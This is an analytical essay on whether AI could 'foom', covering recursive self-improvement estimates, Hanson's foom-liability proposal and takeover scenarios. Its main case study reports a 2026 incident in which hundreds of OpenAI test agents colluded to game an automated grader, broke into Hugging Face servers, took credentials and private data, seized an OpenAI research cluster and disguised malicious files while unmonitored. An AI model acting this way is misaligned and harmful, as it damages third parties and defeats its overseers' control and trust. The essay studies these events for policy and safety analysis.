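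The more careful estimates of algorithmic progress are near the bottom of the range. Eth and Davidson think software efficiency doubles about every six months, or fourfold a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the computing power needed to match the language model GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is only about 2.5-fold a year, which combines with fivefold annual growth in hardware to give 1.1 orders of magnitude a year. They add that a fuller account would also include progress on useful tasks.

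The scenario's version of 2027 passes the test. OpenBrain's multipliers from January to September add up to more than eight years of ordinary research on algorithms in eight months. Even if an ordinary year of research makes algorithms only three times better, they would improve about 10,000-fold, before counting any new hardware. The scenario would fail the test if algorithms reached their limits after five ordinary years' worth of progress.

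Davidson's later forecast implies that a jump of roughly the size Barnett has in mind is more likely than not once AI can do all of AI research. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. Three years of progress at recent rates is between 3.5 and 7.4 orders of magnitude.

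Barnett could accept that figure and still doubt that foom will happen, because he expects less capable AI to have transformed the economy by then. A reader asked him about Davidson's older economic model, in which software improves by six orders of magnitude and hardware by three in the year when AI becomes able to do everything. In that model, five years of double-digit economic growth come before the jump. Barnett also doubts the jump itself. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a DeepLearning.AI article about recursive self-improvement, quotes him as saying that "data and compute bottlenecks" stand in the way.

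### What companies have measured

In September 2026, twenty-two researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Those who work at companies signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The paper cites Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

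That is a very fast rise, but a share of the work is different from a gain in speed. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly, and that this work used to take 26% of the time. The other 74% would take as long as before, so research would go at most

1 ÷ 0.74 = 1.35 times faster

AI would have to take over at least 90% of research to make it ten times faster. The true gain could also be smaller than 1.35, because AI may be doing extra work that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic is also measuring its own research, and it has a commercial interest in a favorable result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an AI that designs its own successor without human help and says, "We are not there yet". It adds that this outcome isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

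*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) offers a stricter test for recursive self-improvement. An AI must help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and this must continue over a series of systems. A company could hand all its research to AI and still fail the test if each generation needed as much work as the last to make a comparable improvement.

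Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists, try to measure whether the loop is strong enough. They describe each link in it by an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms affect the search for new ones directly, usually by using up the easy ideas, and also indirectly by making AI systems more capable researchers. Progress accelerates without any extra people or computers if

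a + (b × c) > 1

Here *a* is the direct effect of better algorithms on the rate of discovery, *c* is their effect on AI capability, and *b* is the effect of AI capability on the rate of discovery. With invented values of 0.5 for *a* and 0.8 for *c*, the total, *a* + *bc*, is 0.82 if *b* is 0.4, and progress slows down. If *b* rises to 0.7, the total is 1.06 and progress speeds up. A shortage of data, experiments or human judgement would lower *b* or *c*, so an acceleration could start and then stop.

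They measure AI capability with Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In their model, AI progress accelerates and sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity, and 15% to a fourfold gain. So the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, but they think it has been getting stronger.

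The comparison of 9% with 15% is shaky. Two of the economists work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find none of the proposed bottlenecks convincing enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They want companies to publish more data, such as how fast their algorithms improve and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

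Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors are more worried. 董's *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news article about their paper, reports that they cite central estimates of *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If returns like these continue after full automation, AI progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half. They say limited hardware, tasks that resist automation, or diminishing returns could prevent this.

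Even a strong loop might not produce a foom. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as scoring well on AI research tests, from broad ones that matter in the wider economy. An AI could improve quickly at narrow tasks and remain ordinary at politics, logistics or war. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the improvement can also happen across a whole system of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. If Anthropic's research sped up tenfold in this way, a company with human managers would pull ahead, rather than a single AI. This would become a foom only if the company's AIs began to pursue shared goals of their own, as Agent-4 does.

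### Whether the owners can still stop

AI companies paused some of their training in 2026, so the people in charge can evidently still halt work on their own models. This counts against any claim that a foom is already under way. It is weaker evidence about later years, because managers have to know that something is wrong before they can decide to stop. In the scenario "AI 2027", for example, Agent-5 keeps evidence of its disloyalty from reaching the oversight committee.

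A company also loses more by pausing as its research speeds up. At today's pace, a two-week pause means losing two weeks of progress, but with OpenBrain's multiplier of 50, it means losing almost two years of ordinary research on algorithms. If the closest rival is two months behind and doesn't pause, the company loses a quarter of its lead. These losses make a foom by that company less likely, but the rival may use the time to get in front.

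Outsiders have other options. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, considers what China might do if America were on course to reach superintelligence three months before it. China might accept defeat, make a deal, or bomb American data centres. Under Barnett's definition, a rival that could have destroyed the computers in time had the means to prevent a foom, even if it was too cautious to act. But the rival would have to notice in time, and a company whose models have just taken over its research might look much the same from outside as it did the month before.

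Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors therefore want governments to place auditors inside the leading companies. According to InfoCom, companies would also have to disclose how much of their research is automated, how fast it is progressing, and where they use AI in high-stakes research decisions. Governments could limit how fast capabilities grow and interrupt dangerous experiments. These measures would give everyone else a better chance of noticing rapid improvement in time to act, but they wouldn't change how fast a company's models could improve on their own.

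## Hundreds of AI agents acting together: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. Barnett leaves open how tightly a group of AIs has to coordinate before it counts as one agent, and these agents cooperated closely enough to raise that question.

Two accounts of the attack came out on 26 August. OpenAI wrote *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and METR wrote *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization.

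### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents find and use security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, gave each a task, and meant them to work separately. Some tasks were impossible, which the test's designers had not intended. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

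Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July one began leaving messages where other agents could find them, and asked for help. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had joined in and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they expected the automated grader to reject such answers, so they spent days working on ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the grader checked only the answer, so they could have passed days earlier, and the attack didn't improve any agent's score.

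The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. It slowed early on the 12th, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. The investigators couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on the 13th and disclosed the intrusion on the 16th. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### One agent or seven hundred

Plausible criteria for counting a group of AIs as one agent include running on the same model, sharing a goal, communicating, dividing the work and not competing with each other.

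The evidence on all of these is weaker because AI agents did much of the reading. The investigators used them because they spent only six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long. They call the agents "often-unreliable" and worry that the summaries exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated. The model that did the reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part in the attack.

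Sharing a model doesn't explain much about why the attackers worked together. About 95% of them were copies of one internal research model, and the other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol cooperated with the others despite running on a different model. Most of the agents in the test never joined the group, though many of them were presumably copies of the same two models.

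**Shared goal.** Redwood Research roughly classified the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. In their reasoning, 97 showed an interest in the grader, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and only 21 in helping other agents or the group. Most seem to have had different tasks but the same grader, and wanted to know how it scored work.

Some agents ended their own runs early, giving up any chance of passing, so that the others could see how the grader reacted. One agent agreed to do this, tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently went ahead after another agent pressed it to keep its promise. Many of the volunteers had little to lose, because they had already concluded that the grader would fail them anyway. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment prepared to run it, but called it off after deciding that the risk to its own task was too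 high. The agents had a common aim but also separate ones, which sometimes took priority. Unlike the parts of a single agent, they sometimes had to persuade each other to make sacrifices.

The agents wrote to each other constantly. They invented ways to address messages, share files and set up personal mailboxes. The agent that started the message board gave its research notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, so work could continue after the agent that began it had stopped.

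But anyone could post under any name, and one agent accidentally impersonated another. At least 19 agents then published cryptographic keys, which let others check who had sent a message. The keys made the group better at acting together, but only separate parties need to check who they are hearing from. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the copies of Agent-5 share a memory bank.

**Division of labour.** Different agents searched for information, built tools, tested each other's results and handed out assignments. The newcomer with the large budget sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, and activity fell sharply after the attack's main coordinators and many of the rest stopped running on 12 July. The group clearly meets this criterion, but ordinary companies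 with departments meet it too.

The agents had little to compete over, since one agent passing its task didn't make another fail. They still overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One agent announced a high-stakes step, gave the others about forty seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

At other times the group restrained its members. An agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed this as a form of manipulation, and the first obeyed.

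Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack soon joined in. A few refused because they judged it unethical, and OpenAI says some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. The investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human.

OpenAI concludes that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence", but Barnett's definition doesn't require perfect coherence. For two or three days, the attackers were probably united enough to count as one agent under a generous reading. They seem much less likely to have stayed united if they had succeeded, because they were united by the goal of passing a test and might not have shared any other.

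### How far it was from a foom

After one agent showed the others a way in, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. But Barnett counts growth as quick only if others notice it too late or cannot prevent it. Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, and OpenAI could end their runs at any time.

OpenAI was slow to realize that it needed to act. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an unauthorized message board and others reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant the messages were. An alert on 19 July led the company to its own agents, about eight weeks after the first signs. A project that doubled its capability every week would become 256 times as capable in that time.

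The delay was avoidable. OpenAI monitors the reasoning of many of its models, but it wasn't doing so in this test. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is a company's favorable estimate of its own product, made in hindsight, but even a much worse monitor would probably have detected hundreds of agents discussing a break-in. People could have prevented the attack with tools they already had, so the attack doesn't meet Barnett's condition.

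The agents fell even further short on power. They ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, by Hugging Face's account, the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be related to tests like ExploitGym. The agents lost their access once Hugging Face responded. A foom would require them to comfortably beat Hugging Face, OpenAI, every government and every other AI at once. Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI defeats all of humanity, involves several hundred million copies of AI, or hundreds of thousands for each agent in this attack.

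The group did become more capable than its members. METR and its co-investigator think the group reached results that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. This is more worrying for relative power than anything they did to Hugging Face, because only OpenAI could switch all of them off. OpenAI kept that ability and began stopping the runs on the day of the alert.

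Humans ran both companies throughout, and no earlier automation had made humans obsolete, so the event clearly meets two of Barnett's conditions. It arguably meets the one about acting as a single agent, but it fails on speed and power. The attack is therefore not a foom under his definition, which doesn't distinguish partial matches like this one from ordinary equipment failures.

### A price for partial matches

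Hanson has proposed a rule that does distinguish between them. In *Foom Liability* (2023), he suggests making the owners of AI systems pay extra when the harm their systems cause resembles a foom. He wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk of foom is high and have few downsides if it's low, so that people who disagree about the risk could accept it.

He starts with the full scenario, in which an AI whose task is to improve itself finds an unusually big innovation. The innovation stays secret, helps with a very wide range of tasks, and keeps producing rapid gains over many orders of magnitude. The AI also becomes an agent that can act on a wide scale, and its values in effect change radically. Its owners either notice nothing of concern or don't act on what they notice, until the AI can hide its plans or escape their control and resist opposition. It keeps growing and then kills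 everyone.

Because this story needs so many things to happen, Hanson expects many near misses for every case in which they all do. An AI might try and fail to hide its plans or to escape its owners' control. It might succeed at both but lack the broad abilities needed to cause an existential disaster. If near misses were expensive, and more so the closer they came to disaster, owners would take precautions that also made the worst case less likely.

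Courts usually hold drivers liable for an accident only if they were careless. For unfamiliar dangers such as dynamite or a pet tiger, where it's hard to judge how much care is enough, they apply strict liability, which makes owners pay however careful they were. Hanson wants strict liability for AI. He adds punitive damages because some harms will escape any penalty, and compulsory insurance because the harm could exceed the owner's wealth. The damages are

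D = (M + H) × F^N

*H* is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose *M*, a fixed amount above zero, and *F*, a multiplier above one. *N* is how many of eight conditions helped cause the harm.

Suppose that *M* is $1 million, *H* is $10 million and *F* is 3. Then an owner pays

N = 0: 11 million × 1 = $11 million

N = 4: 11 million × 81 = $891 million

N = 8: 11 million × 6,561 = about $72 billion

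Each condition met triples the bill, so the number of conditions soon affects the total more than the amount of harm does. Because of the fixed amount, an owner with all eight conditions met would owe about $6.6 billion even if there was almost no damage.

The next table applies the eight conditions to the Hugging Face attack. It's an illustration of how the rule works, not a legal finding.

| Hanson's condition | Arguably met? | Reported facts |
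|---|---|---|
| Self-improving | No | The agents built better tools but did not redesign the models they ran on |
| Agentic | Yes | They made plans and carried them out over several days |
| Wide scope of tasks | Doubtful | GPT-5.6 Sol can do many kinds of work, but the harm came from hacking |
| Intentional deception | Yes | Some agents gave malicious files innocent-sounding descriptions |
| Negligent owner monitoring | Yes | Staff saw signs in late May, and OpenAI did not monitor the agents' reasoning during the test |
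| Values changing greatly | Doubtful | Some agents dropped their own tasks to work for the group |
| Fighting its owners for self-control | Doubtful | Agents took over an OpenAI research cluster, but OpenAI describes no attempt to resist a shutdown |
| Stealing non-owner property | Yes | Agents took login credentials and private data |

Under the invented figures above, OpenAI would owe $891 million if a court accepted four conditions, and about $24 billion if it also accepted the three doubtful ones. Lawyers would therefore argue most over words like "greatly" and "wide", which Hanson doesn't define.

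The condition about monitoring also conflicts with Hanson's reason for choosing strict liability, which is that nobody knows how much care is enough. A court would have to answer that question to decide whether an owner's monitoring was negligent. That might not be difficult in this case, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, citing the company's own technical report, that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. In other cases, the court would have to set the standard that strict liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

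A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the attack under California's existing laws on computer access and unfair competition, according to National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. Hugging Face is not a party to the case, according to Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI por dejar que sus agentes de IA* (2026). The nonprofit says the attack harmed it because it had to divert staff and money to explain the attack to regulators and civil society. It wants a court order that keeps OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and makes the company change how it develops AI. OpenAI calls the suit baseless.

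California's attorney general also sued, on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK, he alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, and asks for $2,500 from each defendant for every violation he can prove. No court has tested the allegations. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. Even if a court counted each one as a violation, which would be excessive, each defendant would owe $44 million. Under Hanson's rule, the penalty per violation would rise if the agents had deceived anyone or turned on their owner, but in this suit it would not.

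### Whether anyone would be left to sue

One critic objected that liability covers harms, not risks. If an AI kills everyone, nobody is left to sue, so the threat of damages can't deter the outcome that matters most.

Hanson's answer is to make the owner pay for near misses, which are smaller disasters that happen for the same reasons as the big one, while there are still victims to compensate. A defender of the proposal gave the example of a company that lets its AI send emails without limits or supervision. The same carelessness could allow a fraud that costs a few people their savings or a plot to engineer a pandemic. Damages for the fraud would push the company to supervise its AI, which would also help prevent the pandemic. The critic accepted much of this after realizing that Hanson wanted to increase the damages for actual harms, not penalize cases in which nobody gets hurt.

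The Hugging Face attack gives this answer some support. OpenAI later tested how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. So a precaution that OpenAI already used for its customers might have prevented much of the trouble, and the prospect of a large bill would have given the company a reason to use it in the laboratory. Nobody knows whether such precautions would work against an AI capable of foom.

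The answer is weaker against an AI that behaves well until it is sure of winning. Such an AI causes no near misses, so its owner never pays and has no smaller disaster to learn from. Fear of having to pay might still make the owner careful, but only if the owner thinks a near miss is likely, and the most reckless developers may not think so.

Hanson's proposal may also fail to penalize an attempt that hurts nobody. Another writer imagined an AI that hacks and blackmails its way into apparent control of several nuclear arsenals, then gets shut down without clear harm to innocent people. The writer thought the penalty should be about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten. Hanson's formula gives $6.6 billion if all eight conditions hold and the harm is zero. But when someone asked him what a near miss was, Hanson said that one party must have hurt another in a way it had a duty to avoid.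 If he meant that strictly, the AI's owner might owe nothing in this case.

The same writer still favoured the idea, and wanted the most ambitious AI companies to carry insurance against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. The writer thought insurers would have better reasons than politicians to study the risks, but guessed that liability would supply only about a tenth of the ideal incentive, because no company can pay for human extinction. The writer gave compulsory foom insurance a 5% chance of producing an important safety benefit. Some countries might also license insurers that could never pay a large claim. Yudkowsky, who thinks foom far more likely than Hanson does, made a similar point about differences between countries: "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping."

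Hanson later added that victims should receive not much more than *D*, and the rest should go to a much more diffuse recipient. He presumably meant *H*, the harm itself, since *D* is already the whole sum. The change is sensible because people who expected to collect about 89 times their losses, as in the example with four conditions, would have little reason to protect themselves.

### Two lists with different purposes

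Hanson's list includes self-improvement, greatly changed values and careless owners, none of which Barnett requires. Hanson's rule also applies only when somebody is harmed, so the owner of an AI that foomed and then only cured diseases would pay nothing.

The rule also makes it matter less whether the 700 agents counted as one AI. By "agentic" Hanson means that an AI acts as an agent, not that a group of AIs acts in unison. OpenAI would owe damages whether the agents acted as a swarm, one led the others, or they all happened to break into the same company in the same week.

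Hanson doesn't specify who is in charge of the world when the harm happens. His rule requires courts that can make an owner pay, but AI could have replaced every human judge in those courts. An AI that overthrew such a world could meet all eight of his conditions, and Barnett still wouldn't call it a foom.

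## A superintelligence that appears after AI has replaced human workers

Suppose that by 2045 AI systems about as capable as good professionals run nearly all companies, ministries and armies, and people live on pensions and dividends. Then one of those systems learns to rewrite itself, becomes a superintelligence within two weeks, and takes over from the other AIs. It is a single agent, nobody could have stopped it, and it could beat everyone else combined. This is the scenario Yudkowsky described in 2008, except for the setting. Barnett wouldn't call it a foom, because earlier automation had already made humans obsolete.

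Barnett claims that a takeover in a case like this isn't a foom, because the job of controlling the superintelligence would fall to the AIs then in charge. Barnett also forecasts that AI will replace human workers before a superintelligence appears. These claims are separate, since someone could accept the definition and still expect a superintelligence in 2028, while humans run everything, or agree with the forecast and still call the 2045 takeover a foom.

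The claim about the word makes sense because Barnett wanted to find out what people today should work on. A homeowner who sells up can stop worrying about the roof because the new owner has to fix it, though it may leak as badly as ever. But unlike the seller, humans would still be living in the house. If a superintelligence overthrows the AIs that pay our pensions, we could lose everything along with them.

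### Why Barnett expects ordinary AI to get there first

A large part of society tried ChatGPT within weeks of its release, and Barnett expects future systems to spread at least as fast as smartphones did. He thinks AI well short of superintelligence can automate most labour and speed up economic growth, and that this will move humans out of positions of power before anyone builds a system that can foom.

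Barnett also estimates that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 used about a hundred times more computing than the last. If a training run costs $100 million, two more such steps bring the cost to $1 trillion, and a third brings it to $100 trillion, roughly what the world produces in a year. Cheaper chips would reduce these costs, but not by enough to keep them manageable. In 2023 he thought the trend could last about four years before training took up a significant share of the world economy, and no more than six unless the economy grew rapidly. So if a foom needs far more computing power than today's largest projects have, ordinary AI may have to make the world richer first.

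Automation would also make a takeover harder, because the AI would face a more advanced world. If everyone else becomes a hundred times more capable, an AI needs about 6.6 extra doublings of its own capability to reach the same relative position. That takes less than seven weeks for a system that doubles every week, but more than six years for one that doubles every year. Barnett doesn't mention that automation also gives an attacker more to seize. An AI that breaks into the control software of a robot factory can run the factory without needing human workers to cooperate.

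Regulation or caution might slow the spread of AI. Barnett replies that anything that slows deployment will probably slow dangerous AI too, especially by slowing the growth of computing budgets. This is partly right, since companies with fewer customers have less to spend on chips. But investors also fund companies based on expected revenue, and many rules affect only the use of AI. A law that keeps AI out of operating theatres and courtrooms, for example, doesn't stop a company from using the same model to design its successor.

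In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world*, Davidson explains why permanently holding back AI would be harder than holding back nuclear power. Countries that gave up reactors could burn coal or gas instead, and regulation made reactors more expensive over time. AI has no obvious substitute, and the cost of training an AI to a given level of ability keeps falling, so a rule that makes training prohibitively expensive today may leave it expensive but affordable a few years later.

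Some people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is near make a different argument that would support Barnett. They say that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most jobs. Learning more from each example won't help if the examples don't exist. Simulations won't help much either, because an AI can't grade itself on work it doesn't yet understand, and nobody can simulate customers whose preferences are unknown. If that is right, an AI could become superhuman at running a business or a war only after companies had deployed AI throughout the economy. Barnett's order of events would then follow from how AI learns rather than from how eagerly people buy it. But an AI might not need to be superhuman at most things. Hacking, weapons design and persuasion might be enough, and AI can practise at least hacking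 on a computer.

### The objections under Barnett's post

Almost as soon as Barnett posted his definition, a LessWrong commenter objected to the condition that humans still be in charge. He wrote that it didn't seem central to foom because "physically these are wholly unrelated things". A program that improves itself goes through the same steps whether people or other programs run the government. Barnett had said that recursive self-improvement could cause a foom only if it came before widespread automation. The commenter replied that this was true only because Barnett had defined foom that way.

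This is correct about the self-improvement, and Barnett didn't dispute it. Who is in charge can still physically affect the outcome, because a government of fast AIs might notice an intelligence explosion in minutes and respond in seconds. That would affect whether the growth was quick in Barnett's sense, but he already has a separate condition for speed.

The commenter then objected that the AIs running the world after humans would still have to solve the problem of control. "You're right, of course," Barnett answered, but he didn't think we should prioritize problems that our AI descendants will face instead of us. He preferred to make sure that those descendants have the tools to solve them and are aligned with our interests.

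People sometimes work on problems that only their descendants will face. The United States buries waste from its nuclear weapons programme in a salt bed in New Mexico, and its planners have designed warnings meant to last 10,000 years. They accept the responsibility because their country made the waste. The commenter argued similarly that as ordinary AI systems grow more capable, they become the most likely source of a foom, so whoever builds them causes a "foom by proxy". Once a foom began, those earlier systems' good intentions would matter no more than humanity's do now.

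Barnett replied that no system would foom while humans were still involved, and that he doubted any would foom even after that, though he found the very long run hard to predict. The commenter thought this was closer to the real disagreement, and argued that the idea of leaving the problem to our successors adds nothing whether or not a foom is coming. If one is coming eventually, AIs that don't set up defences in time only make things worse, whoever is responsible for them, and if none is ever coming, there is no need to argue about who should deal with it.

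Barnett could escape the dilemma by holding that a late foom is possible but that our successors would handle it better than we can. Hanson makes roughly this point about controlling AI, arguing that people will be much better placed to learn control when actual systems exist, and can use the friendlier ones to help with the others. Barnett instead asked what we could install now that would help our descendants, and whether it would differ from ordinary alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want. The commenter suggested a minimal system, incapable of fooming by design, whose only job would be to set up defences against a foom. He allowed that our successors might build such defences in time, but asked why they would do any better if we hadn't done it at all.

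He had linked the idea of defences to an article on pivotal acts. A pivotal act is a single intervention that prevents anyone from building a dangerous AI later. The usual example is a swarm of tiny machines that melts the chips of anyone who breaks a worldwide ban. Barnett replied that a plan like this almost by definition assumes that a foom is achievable, because a project needs overwhelming power over everyone else on Earth to stop them indefinitely. Without a foom, it could at most delay them, for example through ordinary regulation. So anyone who thought humans could carry out a pivotal act while still running the world disagreed with Barnett's original argument.

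Yudkowsky, who has long favoured the idea of a pivotal act, agrees about the power it requires. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes him as saying that "nothing which can do that is passively safe in virtue of its weakness". The essay concludes that humanity shouldn't encourage any one actor to attempt a pivotal act alone.

The commenter conceded that a pivotal act wasn't feasible in anything like the present world, though it might be after about twenty more years without human-level AI. But he didn't accept that the system carrying it out would be a foom in the sense that worries people. He argued that it could be a narrow tool that reasons only about its engineering task, perhaps even unaware that the outside world exists. Barnett's definition arguably covers such a tool if it acts as an agent, since the definition doesn't require general intelligence. But if people aim the tool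 and decide when to use it, the power it provides belongs to them.

Barnett has the stronger argument on pivotal acts, but he leaves two of the other points unanswered. He doubts that a foom will happen, but gives no other reason why building the systems most likely to produce one carries no responsibility for it. He also doesn't explain why our successors would do better than we would. They would presumably be more capable and have real systems to study, but if they have only a few months between taking over from us and facing a superintelligence, they may have less time to work on the problem than we do.

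### When AI does 60 per cent of the work

The exclusion applies only if humans have lost their position, which can be hard to judge in a partly automated world. For example, AI might do 60% of all paid work while humans still pass the laws, own nearly all the property and command the armies. One company's AI might then quickly become able to defeat everyone else.

A simple calculation gives an idea of what this world would be like. Suppose that every kind of task is necessary, that AI does its share at almost no cost, and that the workers it replaces move to the tasks that remain. Two and a half times as many people then work on each remaining task, and output rises to

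1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 times

what it was before. People are much richer, and they are not obsolete, since the economy would stop without the 40% they still do.

Who does most of the work is a poor guide to who is in charge. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the paid work, but the ruling families govern. If being in charge means governing, humans are still mostly in charge of the 60% world, so the takeover is a foom despite the earlier automation.

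But the ruling families can also send workers home and hire others. If the government of the 60% world switched off its AIs, output would fall by 60%, from 2.5 to 1, even if people could instantly return to their old jobs. That is more than twice as deep as the fall in American output during the Great Depression. A government might never dare to do this, even if it had the legal power. The table keeps AI's share of the work at 60% and varies what humans can do.

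| What humans can still do | Are they mostly in charge? | Is a sudden takeover by one AI a foom? |
|---|---|---|
| Make the main decisions, understand them, and survive without AI for a while | Yes | Yes |
| Reject what AI proposes and enforce the rejection, though they rarely do | Probably | Probably |
| Reject it on paper, but only through police and armies that AI runs | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Neither reject it nor vote out whoever decides | No | No |

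Barnett's forecast holds only if the world reaches the bottom of this table, or close to it, before a system can foom. His evidence about ChatGPT and smartphones is about how fast people start using a technology. Hundreds of millions of people adopted smartphones, but this did not displace parliaments.

A world like this may not last long. In a separate sketch of how AI might go wrong, Barnett imagines AI and robots going from producing about 10% of output to nearly all of it in one to ten years. If their share rises evenly, it passes 60% after about seven months in the one-year version and five and a half years in the ten-year version. A foom in the one-year version could begin with elected humans firmly in control and end a few months later with none of them mattering, so what to call it would depend on exactly when the AI pulled ahead.

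### Years of fast growth and then an explosion

Davidson's model of takeoff is the most detailed attempt to work out what order these things might happen in. It describes a feedback loop in which people spend more on chips and research as AI becomes more useful. This spending increases effective compute, which lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. Those tasks include designing chips and algorithms, so the loop speeds up.

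In the median scenario that a reader put to Barnett, five years of double-digit growth precede the explosion. The explosion comes late because the tasks AI can't do limit everything else, as the calculation for the 60% world shows.

| Share of tasks AI does | Output (1 = before automation) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

Going from 20% to 50% raises output by a little over half, while going from 95% to 99% multiplies it by five. Davidson's model is much more complicated and lets people substitute some goods for others, but output in it also surges near the end.

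If a superintelligence arrived after five years of rapid economic growth, humans would very likely still be running the governments, so it would be a foom if one agent pulled ahead. The world would already have changed a lot, as in Barnett's scenario. Growth of 10% a year for five years makes the economy 61% larger, and 20% a year makes it two and a half times as large. But growth doesn't remove anyone from power. China's economy grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades after 1978, with the same party in charge throughout.

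Davidson's estimate that it will take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of the work to AI that can do all of it makes this problem worse for Barnett's forecast. His intuition for such a short gap comes from brain sizes. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of ours, and he reckons that developers train AIs with "brains" about three times bigger each year. If they grew ten times bigger each year, AI would make the jump from chimpanzee to human about twice a year. He calls this comparison really rough, and it is, because nobody knows whether size has the same effect on a trained model as on an ape.

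He also expects AI to automate AI research before most other work. Researchers understand their own jobs, need no outside customers, and earn so much that doubling their productivity pays better than doubling almost anyone else's. By the time AI can do 20% of the tasks in the wider economy, it may be able to do 40 or 50% of those in AI research. If that ratio holds, AI will be able to do all of AI research when it can do only 40 to 50% of everything else. On a steady three-year path from 20% to 100% of tasks in the wider economy, that happens after 9 to 14 months. Because firms take time to buy and install AI systems, they would be using AI for less than it could do, and people would still be doing more than half of the work at that point.

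The dates are much less certain than the order of events. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* finds that the model reaches full automation in 2027 on its aggressive settings and in 2040 on its best-guess ones. It also varies the setting for how much researchers gain by working in parallel. At the usual value of 0.7, ten times as many researchers make progress about five times faster (10^0.7). At 0.1, they make it only about 1.26 times faster. With the best-guess settings, lowering the value to 0.1 delays full automation by only about five years. So the model's date doesn't depend very heavily on having large numbers of AI researchers, and someone who rejects the claim that they would speed up progress a lot can still accept much of the rest.

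Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who writes at Planned Obsolescence, describes the disagreement in terms of physical technology, such as batteries, robots and spacecraft. She asks what would happen if AI could do all of scientists' intellectual work in 2028. On the fast view, AI improves its own software until it far surpasses humans within months. Physical technology barely changes in that time, then advances by centuries in weeks or months. On the slow view, this self-improvement speeds up only once machines also do the physical work of building chips, power stations and more machines, so everybody sees the factories before superintelligence appears. Even this slow takeoff makes the world unrecognizable in only a few years.

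Barnett's forecast is almost certainly wrong on the fast view, because people would still hold nearly every job outside the AI companies when the explosion began. He could be right on the slow view, but it would take a separate argument to show that automating factories leads to humans losing control of governments.

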